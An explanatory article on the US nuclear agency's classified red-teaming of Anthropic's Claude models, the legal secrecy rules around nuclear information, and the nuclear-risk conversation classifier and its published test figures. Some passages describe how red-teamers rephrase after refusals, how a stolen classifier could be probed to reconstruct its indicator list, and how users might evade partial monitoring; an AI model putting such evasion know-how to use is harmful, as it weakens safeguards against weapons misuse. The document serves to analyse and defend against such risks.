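# Classified US government testing of commercial AI models for nuclear and radiological knowledge

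## Nuclear secrecy and the problem of testing a public chatbot

Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy (DOE) responsible for nuclear weapons, has tested AI models from Anthropic, a private company, to find out what they could teach someone who wants to make a nuclear or radiological weapon. Anthropic's Claude models are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write answers to questions, and the public uses them as a chatbot. NNSA staff spent the first year on red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system produce harmful results. NNSA, the DOE laboratories and Anthropic then built a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations about nuclear matters as concerning or benign. Anthropic compares it to an email spam filter.

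The arrangement addresses a legal difficulty in checking a chatbot's answers about nuclear weapons. If a user asks Claude about the inner workings of a weapon, Claude's fluent technical answer may be a muddled version of an encyclopedia article, or it may be correct on a point that the US government has kept secret for decades. To find out which, Anthropic would have to compare the answer with the real design information, which a company may not lawfully hold without government authorization. Anthropic describes the task as "challenging for a private company acting alone," but it is closer to impossible for the questions that matter most.

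### The parties

NNSA keeps the US nuclear stockpile safe and reliable and works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and materials. According to the Department of Energy's *AI* page, DOE, through NNSA, also leads the government's testing of frontier models (the most capable ones) for nuclear and radiological risk, but only coordinates assessments of chemical, biological and other threats across the government. Within NNSA, the testing is handled by the office for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, which focuses on the danger of terrorists and more states acquiring weapons.

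Three weapons laboratories hold much of the design knowledge: Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. Anthropic says "DOE national laboratories" helped build the classifier, but doesn't name them. Amazon Web Services supplies the cloud computing. Anthropic calls the cooperation voluntary.

### What the Atomic Energy Act makes secret

Congress first passed an Atomic Energy Act in 1946 and replaced it in 1954. Section 11y of the 1954 Act, which stands in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, contains the definition on which everything else here depends. Restricted Data means "all data concerning" three subjects:

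1. the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
2. the production of special nuclear material;
3. the use of special nuclear material to produce energy.

The definition excludes information that the government has declassified or formally removed from the category. Special nuclear material means plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 233 or 235, and any other material the government adds to the list. An atomic weapon is a device that uses energy from fission or another nuclear transformation and whose main purpose is to serve as a weapon, a prototype or a test device. A missile that carries the device is not considered part of the weapon if the two can be separated.

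Read literally, the third subject covers much of the civilian nuclear power industry, though in practice DOE has opened most of that field. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the part of the Code of Federal Regulations that contains DOE's working rules, lists what DOE presumes to be Restricted Data and what it presumes to be open. The presumed Restricted Data includes detailed designs of nuclear explosives, the behavior of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, the vulnerabilities of US weapons, and the details of critical steps in making nuclear material. DOE presumes that basic physics and chemistry are open, as are civilian reactors (though not uranium enrichment technology), the general effects of nuclear weapons, and general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material. DOE can depart from these presumptions when it considers a particular piece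 of information.

The two lists share several topics. Production of nuclear material, for example, is on the open list in general terms and on the secret list in its critical details. A student's conversation with a chatbot could therefore move from open to secret information just by becoming more specific, and someone who does not know where the details become sensitive could not tell when this happened.

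Most other American government secrets are protected under an executive order, which the president issues and can rewrite. The current one is Executive Order 13526 of 2009. Government information becomes secret under this system only when an official decides that it needs protection, and it is then marked accordingly. The U.S. Code definitions that govern NNSA treat the two categories separately. They define "classified information" as information that officials have designated under executive orders, and they give Restricted Data its own entry, which refers back to the Atomic Energy Act.

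Information classified under the executive order can be declassified automatically on a set date or after an event, but Department of Energy (DOE) rules forbid this for anything that contains Restricted Data. A president can replace the executive order, but only Congress can change section 11y. DOE states in *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the Federal Register notice for its current rules, that the Act gives it government-wide authority over Restricted Data, so other agencies that hold such information work under DOE's rules.

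Both systems use the same three levels of secrecy. For Restricted Data, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Introduction* reserves Top Secret for information whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage to the national security." The threshold for Secret is serious damage, and the threshold for Confidential is undue risk to the common defense and security.

### Born secret

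The words "all data," with an exception only for what the government has released, gave rise to the doctrine that nuclear information is born secret. Under this doctrine, Restricted Data is classified from the moment anyone produces it until the government declassifies it. In principle, a physicist who has never worked for the government or seen a secret document could produce classified information in her own research.

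Under DOE's rules for applying the doctrine, new information that falls within the definition counts as Restricted Data until DOE's Director of Classification makes an initial decision about it. The director considers, among other things, whether the information is already so widely known that secrecy would look absurd, whether it would help terrorists or a hostile state develop a weapon, and whether publication would benefit the public. If significant doubt remains about the need for secrecy, the director cannot classify the information.

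The procedure for private work is less sweeping than the doctrine. When someone generates nuclear information outside any government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it, in writing, and neither may delegate the decision. DOE must then announce the determination in the Federal Register, though it need not reveal any details. The physicist's correct design could therefore be secret as soon as she sketches it, on a strict reading, or only once the Secretary signs, on a milder one. The courts have not settled whether the doctrine is constitutional (the government's 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive* ended without a definitive ruling), and how it applies to text that a language model composes is also unclear.

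Even the milder reading creates a problem for a company that wants to test its own model, because DOE applies its rules to any person who generates information with "the potential to be" Restricted Data. Anthropic could hire talented physicists without clearances to work out an answer key from first principles, but the key would be useless if they got the answers wrong and might contain Restricted Data if they got them right.

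### Who may see it, and what they may say

Access to Restricted Data requires a security clearance and a need to know the particular information. DOE's Q clearance covers the Top Secret and Secret levels, and the lower L clearance covers Confidential. Under the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* and the sections that follow it, employees of private contractors and licensees can have access, as can defense personnel whose duties require it, once DOE has found that their access will not endanger the common defense and security.

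An AI company could in principle obtain clearances for some of its staff, but those employees still could not tell uncleared colleagues what they had learned, and those colleagues would include most of the people who train and repair the model.

DOE's rule about comment makes matters harder still. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or expand on the classification status or technical accuracy of suspected secrets in the open literature. DOE says comment can do more damage than the original publication because it reveals which of many claims is true. An unauthorized disclosure does not by itself declassify information, although DOE will consider declassifying it if the disclosure is sufficiently authoritative.

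DOE wrote the rule before public chatbots existed, with books and articles in mind, but the same reasoning applies to chatbots. Language models learn from public text, which DOE acknowledges may contain information that is still Restricted Data. A model could repeat such a passage among a dozen mistaken ones. A weapons designer who read the output would recognize the true statement but could not simply tell the company which one it was. Without that information, the company's engineers would not know which answers to suppress.

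### Controlled but not classified

The law provides a middle tier between secret and public information, which requires no security clearance but which the holder may share only with approved recipients. In the nuclear field, its main statutory basis is Section 148 of the Atomic Energy Act. This section lets the Secretary of Energy restrict unclassified information about the design of nuclear facilities and the security measures that protect facilities and materials. It also lets the Secretary restrict information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons even after the government has declassified it.

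Congress allowed the Secretary to use this power only after finding that disseminating the information could reasonably be expected to do significant harm by making theft, sabotage or the illegal production of nuclear weapons significantly more likely. The restrictions must also be the minimum needed.

A classification guide tells officials which details are secret. Some guides are unclassified, but DOE's rules still require agencies to safeguard them and share them only with people who have a need to know. An unclassified guide lets readers recognize a sensitive subject without revealing the sensitive facts.

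NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators that serves a similar function. The indicators are topics and technical details that mark a conversation as possibly about weapons development. According to Anthropic, NNSA wrote the list "at a classification level such that it could be shared with our team." Anthropic does not specify the level, so its account alone does not establish which legal rules protect the list. Still, the middle tier shows how such a list can exist, since the law allows the government to treat knowledge of which subjects deserve attention differently from the more sensitive knowledge of the answers.

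### Nuclear explosives and radiological devices

NNSA tests AI models for knowledge of two very different kinds of weapon. A nuclear explosive releases energy from the nuclei of atoms and can destroy a city. A radiological device, or "dirty bomb", scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, exposing people to radiation and forcing the authorities to evacuate and clean up the contaminated area.

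A nuclear explosive needs special nuclear material, which takes large industrial plants to produce and which governments guard closely. A radiological device could use many of the substances that the U.S. Code calls byproduct material, which include radioactive products of reactors and particle accelerators, and sources of radium-226. These substances have ordinary uses in medicine, research and industry, and far more places hold them than hold plutonium.

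The knowledge also differs. For a nuclear explosive, the guarded subjects are weapon design and production of the material, which states have researched in secret for decades. Hospitals, industrial users and radiation-safety officers use most of the knowledge about radioactive sources in their work, and could not do their jobs if it were secret. The more sensitive knowledge concerns how particular sites protect what they hold. Section 147 of the Act therefore lets regulators forbid disclosure of a license holder's detailed security measures for byproduct material, but does not restrict the science.

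The definition of Restricted Data does not include byproduct material, so the born-secret doctrine covers radiological devices poorly. It may still apply to some information about them. A lawyer could try to fit radioactive decay within the broad statutory phrase "nuclear transformation," and one of DOE's criteria for secrecy is whether information would help terrorists use special nuclear material in an attack, which could include scattering it. Officials can also classify government studies of radiological attacks under the executive order. But a company could lawfully assemble a good part of a radiological test from public sources, with help from experts who hold no clearance. NNSA's advantage in radiological testing comes more from experience, and from whatever the government has classified by order, than from a legal monopoly over the subject.

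### What a test consists of

A test of a model involves the model itself and the test content, which consists of the questions, the reference answers and the grading judgments. When the subject is nuclear weapons, this content can remain sensitive after the test is over, unlike that of an ordinary school exam. The reference answers may be Restricted Data, a pointed question may reveal what weapons designers worry about, and marking the model's answer "correct" confirms that it is true.

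The testers hope to measure the model's uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other sources. A correct answer is not enough to show uplift, since the user might have found the same fact in any university library. Section 148 uses a different baseline, under which the Secretary may consider how likely illegal weapons production would be if the information had never been available at all. Information can therefore be sensitive enough to control and yet give a chatbot's user almost no uplift, so an evaluator has to judge the two separately.

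Anthropic can give the government access to Claude without learning any weapons secrets, but NNSA cannot send its answer key to Anthropic. NNSA therefore tested Claude in a Top Secret computing environment, where its own staff could ask the questions and judge the replies.

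## How NNSA tests Claude in a Top Secret environment

Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has published a protocol for these tests. Some of the steps are known from scattered remarks, mostly by Anthropic, and a few others are almost certain given the secrecy rules.

### Putting a copy inside

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. When members of the public ask Claude something, the question travels over the internet to a computer that holds the weights. NNSA's testers could not work like that, because a sensitive question would leave the government's control when they sent it. They needed a copy of the model on a closed network. This is an inference, since neither NNSA nor Anthropic has described the installation, but it is hard to see how else the test could have worked.

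In February 2025, when Anthropic announced that it would take part in a DOE event for scientists, it said it had worked with NNSA and the DOE laboratories to evaluate a model in "a Top Secret classified environment." It made much the same statement to a federal court in the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that opened its lawsuit against the government.

Amazon's role is less clear. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, the first public account of the testing, reported in November 2024 that Anthropic had used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. This probably means that Amazon hosted the copy in a cloud it runs for classified work. Amazon was already an NNSA supplier. One of its executives, David Appel, said in an announcement by NNSA (2026) that the company had powered the agency's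 move to the cloud "from day one." But which cloud held Claude, and who installed it there, is not public.

"Top Secret" is a level of secrecy, whereas Restricted Data is a category of information, and a network approved for one may not be approved for the other. In that same announcement, from June 2026, NNSA introduced a cloud for Secret Restricted Data and called it the first to receive "enterprise authorization" for such material. The environment that held Claude two years earlier may therefore have had a narrower approval, perhaps for this one project, or no approval for Restricted Data at all. Without approval, the testers could not have included Restricted Data in their questions, and they would have had to judge the answers from memory or on a separate system. A narrower approval seems more likely because, on the strict reading of the born-secret doctrine, a correct answer from Claude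 could itself be Restricted Data, and NNSA would have wanted a lawful place to keep it.

### Questioning and judging

According to Anthropic, NNSA staff did the red-teaming. The company wrote in February 2025 that the national laboratories also took part in the evaluation. A red-teamer typically starts with a question, reads the reply, then presses for detail or rephrases the request if the model refuses. It is unknown whether NNSA's staff worked in this open-ended way, used a fixed list of questions, or did both.

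Accounts differ slightly on the purpose of the questioning. Axios wrote in 2024 that NNSA wanted to see whether people could abuse the models to develop weapons. In February 2025, Anthropic described a broader purpose that included how language models might help address nuclear risks as well as add to them. In August 2025, Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* described the partnership as a search for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments.

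These aims call for different tests. A test of whether Claude could help a terrorist asks for things it should refuse, while a test of whether it could help a government analyst asks for things it should do well. Preventing misuse is the best-supported aim, because it comes from the agency itself. Wendin Smith, then the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that there was a national security imperative to test "AI's ability to generate outputs that could potentially represent nuclear or radiological risks."

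The testers then have to judge the replies, presumably against classified knowledge. It is unknown whether they use a written answer key, and an experienced weapons designer might not need one.

Claude can give different replies to the same prompt, as Anthropic acknowledges in its complaint, which makes it harder to test. A tester who asks once and gets nonsense might get a correct answer on the tenth attempt. In May 2025, Anthropic published biology test results in the system card (the report on a model's testing that a company publishes at release) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. On one set of questions about unusual biology, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but scored 0.81 when only the best of 30 attempts at each question counted. Anthropic preferred the average as a measure of danger, reasoning that a would-be attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right.

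The same reasoning applies even more strongly to nuclear weapons. NNSA's experts can pick the one good answer out of 30, and almost nobody else can. Judging Claude by its best answer would overstate how much it helps an ordinary user, but judging it only by its average might miss the danger from a user with enough training to sort the answers.

### What comes out

The last step is the most clearly documented. Anthropic says in the system card that NNSA "shares only high-level metrics and guidance" with it to protect sensitive nuclear information, and that the company runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations itself. Anthropic doesn't publish the results. Someone with classification authority presumably reviews the summary before it leaves the closed network, though neither NNSA nor Anthropic has described such a review.

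The summary has to be coarse because Anthropic has the same model. If NNSA disclosed a question that Claude had answered correctly, Anthropic's engineers could ask their own copy and obtain a confirmed secret. If the replies varied, they would have a short list of candidates, which is nearly as bad. A single score for a hundred undisclosed questions reveals almost nothing about any of them, but it also gives the engineers very little information about what to fix. The "guidance" presumably fills part of this gap. Two known examples of more specific information are the risk indicators and a set of example prompts, which Anthropic later used for its classifier.

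A few people at Anthropic may be able to see more. In its complaint, Anthropic says the government has provided the security clearances its personnel need for classified work, but the company does not state their level or connect them to the NNSA tests.

In 2024, Anthropic told Axios that it would share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could run their own tests. The secrecy rules also limit this plan, because Anthropic can lawfully give uncleared recipients only what NNSA has released to it in a form they are allowed to receive.

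### From Claude 3 Sonnet to later models

According to Axios, NNSA began testing in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle model in a family of three, about a month after Anthropic released it. The first tests did not cover Claude 3 Opus, the most capable Claude model then available to the public.

The pilot then added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024. The pilot was due to run through February 2025. An Axios newsletter described it as "just extended" to that month so that NNSA could test the newer model, but Axios corrected this in its main article, so February seems to have been the planned end.

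In October 2024, six months after the testing began, President Biden issued a national security memorandum that called on DOE and other agencies to conduct AI safety tests in classified settings. Axios wrote at the time that it was unclear whether such partnerships would survive the change of administration in January 2025. In August 2025, Anthropic said that the evaluations were continuing.

Public sources do not name any model tested after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scientists tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the DOE event in February 2025, but they gave it research problems from their own fields, so the event is not evidence that NNSA's red-teamers tested that version for weapons knowledge. The May 2025 system card describes the partnership as current but reports no nuclear test of either model it covers. The work's future became doubtful in 2026, when President Trump ordered agencies to stop using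 Anthropic's technology and DOE began reviewing its Anthropic contracts and its uses of Claude, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*.

Anthropic has given two dates for the start of the arrangement. The system card dates a "formal partnership" with NNSA to February 2024, but the company's February 2025 announcement and what it told Axios put the start in April 2024. The two sides may have signed an agreement in February 2024 and begun testing that April, once they had a copy of Claude running on a suitable network. The February 2025 announcement fits this reading, since it gives April as the date for the evaluation. Anthropic's August 2025 post fits less well, because it says the company "partnered" with NNSA in April. Anthropic has not explained the difference, and an error in one of the documents would explain it equally well.

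### What the closed network protects

On Anthropic's ordinary service, the company's computers receive every prompt, and its safety systems and staff may examine conversations that look dangerous, as a weapons designer's questions would. On the closed network, the questions, Claude's replies and the testers' judgments all stay under government control. Answering a question does not change a model's weights, so nothing the testers type reaches the version of Claude that everyone else uses.

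However, the closed network does not restrict access to the commercial version of Claude, so anyone using it during the pilot could have asked the same questions. A dangerous answer that NNSA discovered in May 2024 would have been available to those users since March, though they lacked the ability to recognize it as correct.

Testing models before release would close that time gap, and another agency had arranged to do so. In August 2024 NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave its AI Safety Institute (the predecessor of CAISI) access to major new models before and after public release. NNSA's pilot, as far as the record shows, tested models that were already on sale. Anthropic could use the findings to fix the next model or decide what to watch for in conversations, but they came too late to prevent the first release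 of either model tested.

### What an isolated copy can miss

The copy of Claude on a closed network can also be older than the one the public uses. Anthropic released a revised model under the same name, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in October 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, just as the pilot was due to end. Each new version must be transferred into the closed network and perhaps approved again. Hardware can also cause delays. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, which cites the *New York Times*, US intelligence agencies did not have enough of the newest Nvidia chips in 2026 to run current models from OpenAI and other companies. That report concerns the National Security Agency's networks, not NNSA's, so it shows only that classified systems can fall behind.

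The tools around the model may differ too. For its biology tests, Anthropic gives Claude search and research tools and refines the prompts after studying where the model failed. A copy with no internet connection cannot search the web. This mattered little in 2024, when Anthropic's own chatbot could not search the web either. Users can now have Claude find and combine scattered documents, so a test without search would understate that help.

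The public service uses separate systems to detect misuse, and the closed copy may have run without them. That would shift the result in the opposite direction, because the testers would have measured what the model can produce, which may be more than the public service would let a user see.

The most important question is whether NNSA received Claude with its safety training intact. AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but they can also make a "helpful-only" version, which answers nearly everything. If the ordinary version refuses, testers learn that the refusals hold, at least against their own attempts, but not whether the model knows the answer. A helpful-only version shows that directly. Anthropic used helpful-only versions in its biology tests where it had them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* explains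 that the company also gave testers at those two agencies a range of versions, from wholly unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with documentation of the safeguards and live scores from the classifiers.

It is unknown whether NNSA had anything similar. In 2024, Axios described the aim as making sure that Claude "wasn't sharing" dangerous information, which suggests that NNSA tested the ordinary version, but a journalist's summary is weak evidence for a technical point. Later tests could have used one of the "Claude Gov" models that Anthropic now makes for national security customers, though nothing in Anthropic's complaint links these models to NNSA's testing. Anthropic says in the complaint that they refuse less often when asked to handle classified documents or analyze threats, so results from them would not fully apply to the commercial model.

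### Questions, testers and pass marks

Anthropic's biology results show how much a company can disclose about a dangerous subject. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only basic internet resources and some with Claude as well. The group without Claude scored 25 percent on average and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic also disclosed that it considered an uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable and 5 times or more a significant additional risk. It withholds some other biology results as too sensitive, but outsiders can examine these numbers and argue that 2.8 is too lenient or that the groups were too small.

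For the nuclear tests, there is no public information on how many questions NNSA asked, how many testers took part and for how long, whether they scored each answer or wrote an overall opinion, or what they compared Claude with. Without knowing the comparison, readers can't tell whether the results measure uplift.

NNSA may not use a pass mark. When biosecurity experts from the consulting firm Deloitte red-teamed Claude for three days, Anthropic set no numerical threshold and asked for a written judgment of whether releasing the model without stronger safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. NNSA's red-teaming could have worked the same way, although the word "metrics" implies that the agency counts something. Anthropic receives any figures without the details behind them. If a new Claude scored lower than the last one, the company would have to rely on NNSA to tell it whether the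 model had become safer or the questions had become harder.

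## How the nuclear-risk classifier was built and how well it works

The scores and guidance that NNSA released from its first year of red-teaming might help Anthropic train the next Claude, but they were of little use for detecting dangerous conversations on the public service as they happened. For that, Anthropic needed subject experts to describe what such conversations contain, in a form its own staff could lawfully read.

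### The indicator list

NNSA supplied that description as its list of nuclear risk indicators, which it wrote by drawing on the red-teaming. Anthropic says the list should separate conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Neither side has published the list or said how long it is. A subject alone would be a poor indicator, because students, reactor engineers and arms-control analysts all ask about uranium enrichment, and a filter that reacted to the phrase would flag large numbers of their questions.

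NNSA presumably had to leave things out of the list to make it shareable. Some of these omissions do little harm, since Anthropic doesn't need the right answers to notice that someone is asking for a weapon design. But while a classifier built on such a list can help Anthropic count attempts, it can't show whether Claude revealed a real secret or confidently gave a wrong answer.

A more serious gap is that the list must omit subjects whose importance is itself secret. If weapons designers knew that some ordinary-looking engineering problem mattered a great deal, NNSA could not list it without telling Anthropic that it mattered, so a user who asked about it would look like any other engineer. Anthropic cannot find such gaps itself. NNSA could look for them by running classified questions through a copy of the classifier on the closed network, but neither party has said that it did.

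Even without answers, the list could also help a reader who did not know where to start, because it shows what the US government thinks a bomb-maker would need to ask about. Someone who stole a copy of the classifier could piece together a rough version of the list by running thousands of questions through it and seeing which ones it flagged. If other developers also receive the list, for instance through the industry program described on the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page, it could leak from more places.

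A flag gives away less than a grader's "correct" would, because it does not confirm that any statement in the conversation is true.

### From a list to a score

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that works in real time. The company has not said how. Engineers commonly build such classifiers either by giving a language model the written criteria and having it judge each conversation, or by training a smaller, cheaper model on many labeled examples. Axios reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier, which would point to the second method. Anthropic's own post mentions the prompts only for testing.

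However it works, the classifier produces scores, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it flags a conversation. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful conversations but also flags more innocent ones. A detection rate and a false-positive rate therefore describe the classifier at only one threshold. Anthropic has not published its threshold or shown how the results change at others.

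### Why the test used invented prompts

The obvious way to test the classifier was to have experts label real conversations and compare their labels with the classifier's, but neither Anthropic nor NNSA could provide the conversations. Anthropic's belonged to users who had not agreed to let a nuclear weapons agency read them, and the questions NNSA had put to Claude over a year were probably too sensitive to hand over.

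The two sides instead used synthetic prompts, which are test messages written for the purpose. NNSA gave Anthropic a set of example prompts. Anthropic used these to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign, and ran them through the classifier. It sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked that the scores matched each prompt's correct label. Anthropic then refined the classifier based on their comments, and the two sides repeated the cycle.

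FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 synthetic prompts and quotes a company spokesperson who said Anthropic invented them to protect user privacy. Anthropic's post cites both privacy and NNSA's need to keep certain information classified. Synthetic prompts avoid both problems because no user wrote them and, if NNSA chose its examples well, they contain no secrets. This let NNSA's experts read every test message and Anthropic's engineers read every correction.

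Invented prompts also save time, an advantage Anthropic does not mention. Genuine attempts to get weapons help are so rare that the company might have needed years to collect 200 of them.

But the test was an easy one, because NNSA wrote both the indicators behind the classifier and the examples behind the test prompts. A good score therefore shows that Anthropic understood what NNSA meant. It is much weaker evidence that NNSA's list describes how a real proliferator would talk to a chatbot, since neither the indicators nor the examples came from real proliferators. Anthropic concedes that the synthetic data "provided clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges" and that actual traffic was more complex.

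Repeated testing and adjustment can also inflate the classifier's reported score. If engineers adjust a classifier until it does well on a set of prompts and then report its score on that same set, the score will overstate how well it handles new prompts. Engineers can avoid this by holding back some prompts from tuning and using them only for the final test. Anthropic may have done this, or generated a fresh set for the last round, but it has not said so.

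### The published results

One can assess how well the classifier sorts conversations without settling whether it has anything to protect. Some critics doubt that it does. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, for example, considers the classifier moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported results from what it called preliminary testing. The classifier detected 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, it labeled 96.2 percent of the prompts correctly, which Anthropic rounded to the "96% accuracy" that the press repeated.

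Axios first reported that the classifier had mislabeled 5.2 percent of benign conversations as harmful. It later corrected the story, because the classifier had instead labeled 5.2 percent of harmful conversations, or about one in 19, as benign.

Anthropic's text doesn't give the number of prompts of each kind, but the percentages allow an estimate. Since the classifier never flagged a benign prompt, all its errors were harmful prompts that it missed. Those misses made up 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 percent (100 minus 96.2) of all prompts. Dividing one by the other gives the harmful share of the test set:

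3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73

So about 73 percent of the prompts were harmful and 27 percent benign. If the total was a little over 300, about 80 to 85 prompts were benign. The counts must be whole numbers, which narrows the possibilities further. The smallest sets above 300 that fit the published percentages have between 312 and 319 prompts, with 12 misses. For example, a set of 315, with 231 harmful prompts and 84 benign ones, gives all three figures that Anthropic reported. This reconstruction assumes that the figures cover the whole set that FedScoop described, rather than one round of it.

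The classifier wrongly flagged none of the 84 benign conversations in the test, which implies with 95 percent confidence that its true false-positive rate is below about 3.5 percent. A classifier with a 3.5 percent false-positive rate would have about a 5 percent chance (0.965^84) of making no errors on 84 benign conversations. The true rate may be far lower, but the test was too small to distinguish a rate of 3 percent from one of 0.003 percent.

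The detection rate is more certain, because the test contained nearly three times as many harmful prompts as harmless ones. The classifier missed 12 of the 231 harmful prompts, so its true detection rate for prompts of this kind probably lies between 91 and 97 percent. Both ranges understate the uncertainty because they assume that the prompts were independent of one another. Anthropic generated them from a smaller number of NNSA examples, so many were probably similar, and a classifier that gets one prompt right will tend to get similar ones right too.

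The 96 percent accuracy figure, which made the headlines, is the least informative of the three because it depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the classifier. With the same detection rate and no false positives, the same classifier would have scored 99.5 percent if only a tenth of the prompts had been harmful. On real traffic, where almost everything is harmless, a program that never flagged anything would be more than 99.99 percent accurate.

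### What rare events do to a good classifier

Anthropic argues that the absence of false positives matters because nuclear conversations are "rare but high-stakes." Their rarity makes the false-positive rate matter even more than this suggests. Suppose Claude's users hold 10 million conversations, of which 100 are genuine attempts to get help with a nuclear weapon. Both numbers are invented; Anthropic has published neither, and the second is probably too high. At a detection rate of 94.8 percent, the classifier catches about 95 of the 100. The usefulness of those 95 alerts depends on how many false alerts the classifier also raises.

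| False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (the most the test allows) | 95 | about 350,000 | 1 in 3,700 |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 1,000 | 1 in 12 |

If a human analyst needs five minutes for each alert, the alerts in the first row would take about 29,000 hours to read, or 15 people working for a year. Those in the second row would take one person about five months, and those in the third would take two weeks. All three rates are compatible with the published result of zero false positives. Anthropic would need about 3,000 benign prompts with no false positives to show that the true rate is below 0.1 percent, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01 percent.

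The first row is almost certainly too pessimistic. Its rate comes from benign prompts in a nuclear test, presumably about subjects such as reactors and medical isotopes. Most people ask Claude about computer code or cover letters, which a nuclear classifier should almost never flag. If one conversation in a thousand touches on nuclear matters, only 10,000 of the 10 million conversations are difficult to classify. Even at a false-positive rate of 3.5 percent, those would produce only 350 false alerts alongside the 95 real ones. An analyst could review all the alerts in a week, and more than a fifth would be genuine.

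So the burden depends heavily on the volume of innocent conversation about nuclear topics, which jumps whenever nuclear weapons are in the news.

### On live traffic

Anthropic says the classifier incorrectly flagged some conversations that were only about the news soon after the company began using it on real conversations. Recent events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons. Anthropic does not name the events, but it probably means the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. If so, the classifier was already running within a few months of the end of NNSA's first year of red-teaming.

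The same post says that zero false positives in testing suggested the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions." That list doesn't include discussions of current events, which may also have been rare in the synthetic prompts. The false alarms show that a test can miss a category of ordinary behavior if nobody thinks to write examples of it.

Anthropic caught these errors with a second step called hierarchical summarization, in which an AI system reviews many flagged conversations together. A question about how close a country is to building a bomb may look suspicious on its own, but when two hundred people ask it the day after an airstrike, reviewing the conversations together shows that they are following the news. According to Anthropic, this step correctly identified the exchanges as harmless.

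Grouping should work well on false alarms that share a cause. It should help less with a novelist researching a thriller, since nobody else is having the same conversation. It could also hide a real threat if someone who sought weapons help during the same week landed in a large group that the summarizer labeled as current affairs. Anthropic has not said how many false alarms there were, how many the second step removed, or whether anyone checked if it also removed real threats.

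In Anthropic's other example from live use, the classifier flagged deliberately worrying prompts from some of the company's own red-teamers, who were doing routine tests and didn't know it was running. This is useful evidence because the testers had not seen the classifier's criteria and were not trying to help it succeed. But their prompts were meant to look dangerous. Someone seeking a weapon would have good reason to make their questions look harmless, and would be more patient than an employee working through a routine test. Anthropic also doesn't say how many such prompts the red-teamers sent, so outsiders can't calculate a detection rate.

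Neither story shows how many dangerous conversations the classifier misses. Reviewers can recognize a false alarm when they read the flagged conversation, but the missed ones stay among the millions that nobody reads. In the invented example above, the classifier misses five harmful conversations out of 10 million, so an analyst reading unflagged conversations at random would have to read about two million, on average, to find one. Anthropic could instead have testers plant a known number of disguised conversations in live traffic and count how many the classifier flags. The episode with the red-teamers was an accidental test of this kind, but it didn't produce a count.

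In August 2025 the classifier was an experimental addition that monitored only "a percentage of Claude traffic," and Anthropic did not say what percentage. If it was 10 percent, for example, a single harmful conversation had at most a 10 percent chance of being flagged, however good the classifier was. Over 20 separate conversations, each with the same independent chance of inspection, the chance that the classifier flags at least one rises to about 86 percent. That is fairly reassuring if a weapons project would need a long series of questions, but less so if one good answer is enough or if the user spreads the questions over several accounts.

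### Monitoring or blocking

Press accounts disagreed about what happens when the classifier flags a conversation. Salem's *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* (2025) reported that Anthropic was developing a way to block concerning conversations. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) reported that the classifier could block them, and gave conversations about building nuclear reactors as an example. That example is wrong, because NNSA designed the indicators to let through civilian subjects, including reactors.

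Anthropic describes the classifier more modestly. In its short announcement, the company wrote of building "the tools needed to monitor" for nuclear risk, and in its longer post it described the classifier as flagging and identifying conversations. It did not mention stopping a reply in either text. Claude may still refuse a dangerous request because of its training, but that is a separate safeguard.

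Anthropic does block requests in other fields. For its ASL-3 standard, a stricter tier of precautions, it describes real-time classifiers trained to block uses of concern and more powerful offline classifiers that look for attempts to get around the safeguards. Its February 2026 risk report discusses both kinds under chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's post about the biology safeguards for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, a classifier that detects a forbidden request sends the user to a weaker model, Opus 5.

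Anthropic hasn't explained why it chose only to monitor nuclear conversations, but there are some plausible reasons. A false alarm from a monitoring system takes an analyst a few minutes to review and the user never learns of it, while a false alarm from a blocking system can stop a student from finishing her homework. Blocking also gives an attacker instant feedback, so he can rephrase a question until it gets through and learn what the indicator list covers. But with monitoring alone, if Claude did reveal something important, the user would already have it by the time an analyst read the conversation.

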